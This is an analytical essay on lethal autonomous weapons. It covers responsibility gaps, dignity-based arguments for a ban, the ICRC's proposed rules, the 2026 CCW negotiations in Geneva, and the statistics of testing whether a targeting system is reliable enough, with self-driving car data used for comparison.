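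Johannes Himmelreich holds that commanders do have control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, uses a distinction that Himmelreich drew with Sebastian Köhler between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which can be partial or indirect. Khomkhunsorn argues that weak control is enough for responsibility. A drunk driver had weak control when he chose to drink, but a driver whose drink someone spiked did not. A commander who knows that her weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people is more like the first driver, since she chose to take the risk. But drinking before driving is wrong in itself, and deploying a well-tested weapon may not be.

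Porter avoids this difficulty by separating whether a harm is *attributable* to someone, so that we can fairly judge that person by it, from whether the person is *blameworthy* for it. She thinks that harm by a machine is attributable to the people who delegated the task to it, even if none of them foresaw the harm. They are blameworthy if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if their purpose did not justify taking that risk.

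In one of her examples, an autonomous missile destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory in the mountains. The explosion kills nobody, but debris contaminates the only clean drinking water for a village of about 100 people. On Porter's account, the army has to answer for the contamination even if nobody expected it. Whether the army deserves blame depends on how carefully it weighed the dangers and whether the factory was worth attacking. This seems the most convincing of these views because it explains why a general may owe the villagers clean water and an explanation without deserving a prison sentence.

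*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than to the technology. Many gaps do arise this way, for instance when an army keeps poor records. But even a well-run army can have an accident that was nobody's fault.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp call such an accident *blameless harm*. In Khomkhunsorn's summary, the person involved did not intend the harm, was neither negligent nor reckless, and could not control what happened. For example, an attentive driver within the speed limit may kill a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. The death is terrible, but no one deserves blame for it. When a machine causes harm that calls for blame, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think we can blame the designers, manufacturers or regulators indirectly. They think the real problem is a *control gap*, where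 a machine lacks enough control over its own behaviour to keep its risks morally acceptable.

This correction is useful because closing a control gap can save lives, while finding a culprit afterwards cannot help the victim. But the pedestrian helped cause her own death, whereas a civilian whom a weapon mistakes for a soldier may have done nothing to cause his. The army also chose to expose him to the danger, so it has a duty to his family, but this doesn't mean that anyone in the army is guilty.

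### Gaps worth having

Danaher described a *retribution gap*, in which a machine causes harm and people want to punish someone but cannot find anyone who deserves it. They may then punish an undeserving person anyway. He later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because people sometimes face tragic choices in which every option is seriously wrong and whoever decides has to live with the choice.

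Suppose two missiles are heading for two villages, and the defenders have one interceptor left. An officer who chooses between the villages may spend the rest of her life thinking about the one she did not save. If a machine follows a rule that both villages accepted beforehand, no officer has to make that choice. Similarly, *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that young soldiers bear much of the moral burden of a country's wars, and that it would be a benefit if autonomous weapons spread responsibility for mistakes among other people.

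The argument is strongest when every option was terrible and the people at risk had a say in the rule. It is much weaker when somebody could have prevented the harm, and an army has an obvious reason to describe its carelessness as a tragedy. The burden of responsibility also does some good. An officer who knows she will have to live with a death may check the target again. If killing becomes easier to bear, armies may do more of it.

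### Blame and the power to act otherwise

We normally excuse people for what they could not have prevented. Porter and Himmelreich can largely respect this rule by judging the decision to use the machine, which someone could have made differently. Simpson and Müller also respect it, but they must accept that no one will be to blame for some wrongful deaths. Champagne and Tonkens always provide someone to punish, but that person may have had no better choice. Strict liability requires only payment from the insurer, which need not have made any decision about the machine.

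Suppose the commander had good evidence when he approved the attack on the compound, and learned only after launch that captured soldiers were inside. The soldiers' families could receive compensation and a full explanation, and he could resign. If he had been able to recall the weapon and had let it continue, the families could also have blamed him for the deaths.

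## Prohibition, and whether a person must judge each attack

Supporters of prohibition would not have let the commander launch a weapon he could not recall. They reject premise 1 of the dilemma, at least for some weapons, because they think no gain in speed or numbers justifies letting a machine decide whom to kill.

Much of their case is that the alternatives have serious weaknesses. Supervisors miss mistakes, designers cannot foresee every situation, and a commander's limits can be out of date an hour after launch. A ban would protect people even if nobody solved these problems. In a joint statement before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also urged states to act before the weapons become part of ordinary military practice. But a very reliable machine would weaken most of these arguments. Some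 lawyers and philosophers therefore argue that a person must make the decision to kill at the time, however accurate the machine is.

### Dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, asked states to suspend work on lethal robots. He argued that a person should deliberate before any life is taken in war, and should bear the weight of the decision. He later added that using an algorithm to select people as targets reduces them to data and leaves them no chance, however small, of appealing to the attacker's humanity.

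The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) draws on the idea of due process. Besides a correct verdict, a defendant is entitled to question whether a rule fits her case and to have someone who understands the question consider it. Asaro thinks a decision to kill is arbitrary unless a person has considered it, so nobody may delegate it to a machine. An enemy soldier gets no hearing, but the person aiming at him can still ask whether the rule that makes him a target fits, for example whether he is carrying his rifle to a checkpoint or bringing it in to surrender.

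Another philosopher, Susanne Burri, doubts that a machine can show disrespect. She thinks a robot following its program is no more inconsiderate than a lion hunting its prey. Her objection seems to miss the complaint, which is about the people who send the robot. Roman officials showed contempt for prisoners by throwing them to the lions, even though the lions did nothing wrong.

Artillery is a more serious problem for the dignity argument. An officer who shells a trench at night never sees the men in it and cannot consider them one by one. If her decision to attack the trench is enough to respect their dignity, another officer's decision to send an autonomous weapon against the armoured vehicles in grid square D-14 may be enough too. Heyns and Asaro could answer that the first officer has evidence that enemy soldiers are in the trench, whereas the second may not know whether her weapon will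 find anyone. But that difference nearly disappears if scouts have just seen the vehicles and the weapon searches for only ten minutes.

Both sides can cite mines. A mine kills whoever steps on it without anyone deliberating about the victim, and about 160 states have banned mines that target people. But they did so mainly because mines go on killing civilians long after a war, and the same treaty still allows mines that target vehicles. A missile has nobody inside, so missile defence raises no question of dignity. It is a problem only for those who want a person to judge every attack, whatever the target.

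Orwell's refusal to shoot the man holding up his trousers gives the dignity argument some support, but the argument is less convincing as an absolute rule. If a human attacker had a 2 percent chance of killing a civilian by mistake and a machine had a 1 percent chance, the civilian would probably choose the machine, and it is not clear that respect for her dignity requires the army to choose differently.

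### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. When his country fights a just war against them, he enlists. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, yet sending him to fight would trouble many people. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser conclude that it matters why someone kills, as well as whom they kill. They argue that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons because it has no reasons, so sending it is like sending a soldier who feels nothing about the people he kills.

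One objection is that the man troubles us because of his hatred, which a machine lacks, and perhaps also because we suspect he will break the rules once nobody is watching. A guided bomb kills without reasons, and nobody objects to it on that ground. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can reply that the bomb carries out a person's decision, while an autonomous weapon makes its own. But if Wood is right that present weapons only execute processes, the person who launches one does the killing, and she may have good reasons. A future machine that really made decisions might also be able to act for good reasons.

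The argument therefore applies only to a machine with enough agency to replace the commander's decision but too little to have reasons, and such a machine may not be possible. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also accept that other considerations, such as a large reduction in wrongful deaths, could outweigh their objection.

### What counts as one attack

If a person must judge each attack, how often they must do so depends on what counts as one attack. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition includes defensive fire but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. The boundary matters because the protocol attaches duties to each attack, such as verifying the target, minimising harm to civilians and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

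Suppose the tank-hunting weapon spends three hours in D-14 and destroys six vehicles.

| What counts as an attack | Number of attacks | When a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mission | 1 | Before launch |
| Each strike on a vehicle | 6 | Before each strike, which requires a working link |

Wood calls the demand for human control over "individual attacks" "a ban in disguise". That is fair if each strike is a separate attack, since no weapon could then choose any of its own targets. But Moyes, who made the demand, reads it less strictly. He and Heather Roff wrote in 2016 that one attack can include several uses of force against several objects, provided that it has boundaries. Without boundaries, an army could call a whole campaign one attack and approve it once. On Moyes's reading, a ship's crew would not have to approve each shot to control a system that shoots down a salvo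 of missiles, but a single approval would not cover a weapon that searched for targets across a province for days.

The choice also affects proportionality. Suppose five of the six vehicles are in empty fields and the sixth is beside a farmhouse where four people are asleep. If the mission counts as one attack, it kills four civilians and destroys six vehicles, which a commander might consider acceptable. If it counts as six attacks, the one beside the farmhouse kills four civilians to destroy one vehicle, which she might well consider excessive. Several states, including Britain, declared when they joined the protocol that they would weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole.

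Even then, the duty to minimise harm would require the commander to leave out the sixth vehicle if she could. The protocol also forbids attackers from bombarding clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were a single target. These rules make it harder to hide a bad strike inside a larger attack, but they do not settle how long or how wide an attack may be. People who reject all autonomous targeting would do better to call openly for a ban than to rely on the word "attack".

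### Strict control unless states agree to relax it

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini think no single level of control suits every weapon. They would require strict control by default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. An exception would have to preserve all three roles of control. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the person does | When it would be acceptable |
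|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | Always |
| 3 | Approves each target that software selects | By agreement, for targets planners have already chosen, or for people and crewed targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Watches and can stop an attack | By agreement, for purely defensive weapons that target objects |
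| 5 | Sets the mission's goals before launch | Never, unless the limits are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the targets |

A salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks would count as level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person has chosen the tanks. Israel's Harpy NG, by contrast, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and in that time a radar on a lorry may move next to a hospital. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat long searches, learning and swarming as reasons for stricter control, so a person would probably have to choose the Harpy's target.

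The main advantage of this default rule is that the strict standard would stay in place if states disagreed. A state that blocks an agreement now remains free to build what it likes, but under the default rule it would block only the exceptions it wants. For the same reason, states that want autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept the rule.

The levels also describe who chooses a target but not how carefully, so an officer who picks names from a computer's list after 20 seconds' thought would satisfy level 2. A weapon meant to attack only objects can still kill people, as Patriot did when it misclassified crewed aircraft as missiles.

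### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses on the target and on how well people can predict a weapon's effects. In August 2026 its representative Gisel stressed that the ICRC did not want to ban all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening these constraints.

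The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), supports three main rules:

- a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires
- a ban on weapons designed or used to target people directly
- a restriction of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships

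The last rule would exclude a civilian bus that an army has borrowed to carry troops, because it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Using such a weapon might in effect mean giving "no quarter", or leaving no survivors, which the law forbids. Criminals, terrorists or police forces might also acquire it, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

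The best counterexample to the view that a person must judge each attack may be a robot sentry in a place where civilians never go. South Korea's Super aEgis II, which guards the border with North Korea, can reportedly fire without human approval. But North Korean soldiers have crossed that border to defect, and a sentry that fired at any human figure would kill them too.

The ban on targeting people does not fully answer the dignity argument, because tanks and warships have crews. A weapon that detects tanks may kill four people inside one without anyone deciding that those four should die. Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to approve that attack, while the ICRC's rule on targets would allow it if the weapon met the other requirements. The ICRC's distinction between people and objects makes more sense as a way to reduce mistakes, since a soldier can surrender at any moment but a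 tank remains a military object.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group finished its report in early September 2026. The report is not binding, but all 128 states in the convention accepted it, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's description of lethal autonomous weapons, its statement that complying with international law requires human judgement and control, and its restrictions on weapons that cannot comply.

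Russia and the United States also secured cuts, according to Human Rights Watch. The final text no longer refers to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it covers only the law of armed conflict rather than all international law. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reports that the two delegations also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack. That provision would have come closest to requiring a person to judge each attack.

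The remaining wording can be read in different ways. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that the references to judgement and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

The description of the weapons is also uncertain. It covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. A radar that sometimes supplies data to an autonomous weapon might therefore count as part of it, and states might have to review the radar as a weapon. The reference to loss of life could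 also exclude a system that can only shoot down uncrewed missiles but include Patriot, which can also kill aircrew.

### Two more years of talks

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it and that nine states, including China, abstained.

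The convention's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia stopped the conference from adopting an agenda on the first day by objecting to the role of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. States then did much of their work behind closed doors and finished early on 21 November.

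The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The word was a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to conference president Julien Thöni. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 on how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and on other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to Anews, so the two years of work could end in voluntary guidelines.

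About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers the weapons, the news site The Insider reports. The United States proposed non-binding guidelines and wanted five years to write them.

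Reports conflict on whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. RBC-Ukraine, relaying The Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, relaying the American broadcaster NPR, counts both among the states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. They may have preferred one position and accepted the other as a fallback.

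Russia received most of the blame for the delays. One diplomat said only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were hiding behind Russia, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. His suggestion seems plausible, since a state that dislikes a treaty can stay silent while another blocks it.

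### Defences that cannot wait

Even if states had agreed to negotiate a ban, they would have had to decide how to treat weapons that must react faster than a person can. Suppose a ship detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away, travelling at 900 metres a second. The missile will arrive in less than 28 seconds. An officer may have time to approve one interception, but not to judge a dozen missiles separately. If a ban made no exception for such defences, sailors would die because a person had to judge each interception, even though the missiles carry no people.

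Both intermediate proposals allow these systems, so missile defence is a good argument against a total ban but not against either proposal. Keeping the exception narrow is difficult. Some tanks carry systems that automatically shoot down incoming rockets, and in a town the explosion can injure people nearby. An army could also describe a gun at a base as a defence against drones and later program it to fire at approaching vehicles.

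### Banning a software setting

A weapon's autonomy can be as hard to inspect as a commander's limits, because a drone that waits for approval before it attacks may look like one that does not. A ban on every weapon capable of attacking without approval may include drones that soldiers always control in practice, while a ban on only unapproved attacks would require inspectors to find out what happened inside a particular drone during a particular attack. Swissinfo reports that before the November conference, the UN and the ICRC could not confirm whether anyone had ever used such a weapon.

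The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. An army would record the human decision behind each attack and give an international body a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The army could keep the record secret unless someone later alleged that a drone had attacked by itself. It would then hand over the record, and inspectors would check it against the fingerprint.

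This would make it hard to invent an operator after the event. But it would not reveal attacks that the army never recorded, and although it could prove that someone pressed a button, it might not show that she had thought about the target. A ban on targeting people might be somewhat easier to check, because investigators could examine captured weapons for software that recognises human figures. They would still have to show that the software fired the weapon rather than just pointing people out to an operator.

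A ban can be useful even when verification is poor, because soldiers can report violations and many governments obey treaties that nobody can fully enforce. But a state that fears a surprise attack will be reluctant to give up a weapon if its enemy could restore the same capability with a software update.

### States that stay out

The 163 states that wanted negotiations could write a treaty outside the convention, for example through the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines. Talks under the same convention in 1996 restricted the mines but did not ban them, so a group of governments led by Canada negotiated a ban elsewhere and signed it the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the trade in these mines almost disappeared and far fewer countries kept making them.

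But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave that treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never accepted the ban. A treaty banning autonomous weapons might be even harder to maintain, since these weapons could give an army a larger advantage than mines do.

A ban limited to weapons that target people would be easier for such countries to keep. They could still use machines to stop missiles and, under suitable limits, to attack tanks. They would give up the ability to attack infantry without an operator, which a small country facing a much larger army may want very badly.

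## Whether a machine's behaviour can be foreseen well enough

Giving up control during an attack is safer if people know beforehand what the machine will do. The engineer who certifies a weapon, the commander who sends it out at night to avoid farmers, and the government that tolerates a certain rate of mistakes all rely on an estimate of how it will behave. If the estimate is badly wrong, their precautions protect fewer people than they think.

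### Reliability, predictability and explainability

*Reliability* is how rarely a machine fails at its task under stated conditions. *Predictability* is how well its user can foresee what it will do. *Explainability* is whether anyone can give the real reasons for what it did.

A machine can be reliable, predictable or easy to explain without being the other two. An anti-tank weapon that attacks every bulldozer it meets is unreliable on a building site, but a commander can predict this and keep it away. A weapon that attacks one bulldozer in 1,000 for no reason anyone can find is much more reliable, but nobody can predict which bulldozer it will attack. A magnetic naval mine is easy to explain, but the sailors who lay it don't know which ship will set it off.

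Explanations help most when they improve predictions. Researchers had a wolf detector with a misleadingly good score. Once they knew that it was detecting snow, they could predict that it would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. Users can often manage without a full explanation, just as drivers can know a car's stopping distance without knowing how its brakes work. The American directive on autonomous weapons similarly requires that trained operators can readily understand the weapon.

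A 2025 draft from the UN expert group, which Wood quotes, required the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. The group dropped this language from its final text. Wood compares an unpredictable weapon to a fragmentation grenade, which a soldier controls without controlling each fragment. If nobody can limit the weapon's effects, he thinks the problem is that it may breach the rule of distinction.

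That may be the right legal description, but armies already know roughly how far a grenade's fragments fly, and the comparison depends on that knowledge. For a weapon that chooses targets with software, someone still has to find the equivalent of that radius, and the obvious way is to test the weapon.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a weapon passes *n* tests without a failure, and the tests are independent of one another. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we look for the *p* that would produce a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

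(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical *rule of three*, if a weapon passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out 1 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and a single failure in those 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

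The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the testers flew the weapon 30 times over each of ten sites, and that whether it fails depends mainly on the site. Their 300 flights then count as only ten trials. Their clean record is compatible with a weapon that fails at up to 26 percent of all sites. If the sites were all in a desert, the testers would learn very little about how the weapon would perform in a forest.

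### Hundreds of millions of miles

Self-driving cars have gone through the largest public test of this kind. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far they would have to drive to show that they are safe. At the time, there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive at least about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show that their death rate is no higher.

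| What the cars would have to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after a perfect record | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's fleet, then the largest, had driven only 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would also need simulations, focused tests and pilot studies. Even with these, they expected some uncertainty to remain when the cars went into public use.

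Ten years later, Google's project is now a separate company, Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its count, they had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance in the same areas (95 percent fewer). They had about 180 crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000 (82 percent fewer).

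These are the company's own figures, but independent researchers have found a similar pattern in a smaller sample. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68 percent lower than human drivers', with 81 percent fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rates at 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company.

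The evidence on injuries is therefore strong. It took much less than 500 years to collect because the cars were more than 20 percent better than people, and a large difference takes less time to detect than a small one.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a perfect record would have fallen just short of their easiest standard. The Arizona news report *Data* counts one death in crashes between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Even if that was the only death in the 271.3 million miles, the 95 percent upper limit would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.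 Any death in earlier years would raise it. The human rate is also a national average for all roads, so it is only a rough comparison for city driving. Waymo's cars probably do cause fewer deaths than human drivers, given how few serious injuries they are involved in, but the count of deaths cannot yet prove it.

### What an average can hide

A good average can hide a situation that the car handles badly. Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) reports that American agencies opened investigations after a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school and others drove past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how the cars dealt with construction sites. Waymo also acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its own record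 nor the human one includes snowy roads.

Waymo could suspend the service because it noticed the problem, and its passengers could travel some other way. An army can also ground a weapon between missions, but it cannot stop one that is already out of contact.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineering mailing list in December 2025, a safety researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. To see how much that earlier confidence matters, suppose a weapon is either good, failing once in 10,000 uses, or bad, failing once in 100, and it then passes 300 tests.

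| Chance that it was bad, judged before the tests | Chance that it is bad after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 31% |

Three hundred tests without a failure are much more reassuring if engineers already had good reason to trust the design. The researcher adds that strong claims remain hard to prove either way. For a weapon with opaque software, that earlier trust may come mainly from people who want to sell or use the weapon.

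### Why war is harder than traffic

Miller contrasts war with chess, where both players know the board, the pieces and every permitted move, and none of these changes during the game. In war all of them can change, and so can the technology. Traffic is somewhere in between. Streets are less orderly than a chessboard, but they change little from week to week, and other road users don't try to trick a car into crashing.

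Even without an enemy, a small change in conditions can make a system that tested well fail. In 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. It had worked with images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 percent of the time, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, but its confidence remained at 90 percent. Setting a high confidence threshold would therefore have given a commander very little protection.

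Better training can make software less fragile. Also in 2021, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared an older image classifier with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Both scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet, a standard test. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions and places, the older classifier fell to 32.6 percent while CLIP scored 72.3 percent. Cummings's doubts about overturned school buses may therefore apply less to newer systems. But the difference between the two models appeared only when they were tested under changed conditions. Neither result shows how well today's military systems perform, and armies have obvious reasons to keep such results secret.

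### An enemy who chooses the conditions

The rule of three assumes that failures happen by chance, but an enemy can look for the conditions in which a weapon fails and then create them. A weapon that misidentifies one scene in 1,000 may fail every time it meets an enemy who has learned which scenes those are.

Deception can also make a bad system look good. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank aiming at a building. A data feed that has always been reliable warns her that civilians are walking past the building. The enemy has replaced the feed with a false one to stop her from firing, but by coincidence there really are civilians outside. She is right to hold fire, but she would have received the same warning if the street had been empty.

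Testers who recorded only whether the soldier decided correctly would count this as a success. To find the problem, they would have to remove the civilians and see whether the warning disappeared. They would also have to test the more dangerous deception, in which the false feed shows an empty street when people are there.

Devitt suggests that a drone that normally confirms a target in several ways, such as its own image recognition, a human operator and separate intelligence, may have to withdraw if the enemy cuts its communications and leaves it with only its camera. This rule is sensible and fairly easy to test, but it lets the enemy send the drone home by jamming it, even though resistance to jamming was one of the main reasons for making it autonomous.

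### Learning and interaction

If a weapon keeps learning after it is tested, the test results may no longer apply to it. Suppose it passed 3,000 tests in March and has changed its own targeting software every night since. By June, nobody can tell from the March results whether those changes have made it better or worse. Miller agrees that such weapons are less predictable, but he thinks this reduces human control without necessarily eliminating it.

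Machines that are predictable separately can also behave unpredictably together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software kept its price just below the other's, while the second seller's software kept its price about 27 percent above the first's. Each rule was simple, but together they raised both prices with every round, and the higher one eventually passed $23 million.

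Two armies could create a similar spiral if each programmed its patrol drones to respond to an approach by moving somewhat closer. Neither army could discover this by testing only its own drones, and neither would have the enemy's drones to test. Even within one force, ten kinds of system form 45 pairs, and 100 kinds form 4,950. The systems in most pairs will never affect each other, but interference can be deadly, as when it gave Patriot the false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

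### Smaller weapons and shorter missions

Miller and Wood reply that commanders can use weapons in ways that make these problems manageable. Wood rules out weapons that learn during a mission. Miller says a weapon's unpredictability may be acceptable if it cannot learn on a mission, carries a small payload, flies only a few kilometres in good conditions and has good sensor data. He also considers how close civilians are, and gives the example of trench warfare in an area they left long ago.

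Preventing a weapon from learning during a mission helps only if engineers retest it after each update, and an army at war may be reluctant to wait for those tests. A weapon that cannot adapt is also more predictable to the enemy. Once the enemy finds a decoy that fools it, the decoy will keep working until the next update.

A short range reduces the number of situations the weapon can meet, so testers can cover a larger share of them. It also limits how far away the weapon can hit something it mistakes for a tank, much as a grenade's known radius limits where it can do harm.

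A small payload doesn't make the weapon more predictable, but it limits the harm from each mistake. That is useful as long as the army doesn't compensate by using more drones, because drones with identical software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, such as fog.

Miller would also consider what is at stake, for instance whether a country is fighting for its survival, as Ukraine arguably is. Fighting for survival may justify accepting more risk, but it doesn't help a commander judge how large the risk is, and an army in a desperate war also has the least time for testing.

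These replies therefore help most with short missions over small, empty areas.

### Results that would settle the question

Before testing begins, someone has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, or the army may be tempted to accept whatever number the weapon achieves. Suppose the limit is one wrongful attack for every 1,000 civilian vehicles the weapon encounters. The evidence needed to show that a weapon stays within that limit would depend on the kind of weapon.

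| Weapon | Results that would justify using it | Could an army get them? |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's defence against missiles | No attacks on friendly aircraft in 3,000 varied approaches, including crowded skies and faulty identification signals | Probably, because it can replay real radar recordings and add live trials |
| An anti-tank weapon that searches a watched field for ten minutes | No attacks on 3,000 civilian vehicles at 100 or more different sites, and good results against people trying to fool it | Possibly, at great expense |
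| An anti-tank weapon that searches a province for days | The same results for every season, landscape and type of vehicle it might meet, against an enemy whose tactics keep changing | Probably not |
| A weapon that targets people | Reliable recognition of civilians and of soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, including those who cannot signal it clearly | Hard to see how, since actors in a trial may not behave like frightened people |

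The 100 sites matter as much as the 3,000 vehicles. If the weapon has no trouble at any of them, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 3 percent on the share of bad sites, provided the testers chose the sites at random from the places where the army will use the weapon.

Showing that a weapon is not good enough takes far fewer tests than showing that it is. If it wrongly attacks three of the first 100 vehicles, testers can stop, because a weapon that met the limit would do that badly less than once in 6,000 such trials.

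Testers should also measure predictability separately from how often the weapon fails. They could show trained officers new situations and ask them to write down what the weapon will do in each. If the officers are often wrong, they do not understand the weapon well enough to set its limits, even if it rarely fails. Testers could also check the weapon's own confidence estimates by seeing whether it is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90 percent confidence.

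An army applying Cummings's standard, that the weapon must do better than a person, would also have to know how often soldiers make the same mistakes. IIHS could compare Waymo's cars with 222 billion miles of human driving, but there seems to be no similar public record of how many bulldozers soldiers encounter and how many they attack. The testers would therefore have to put soldiers through the same trials as the weapon.
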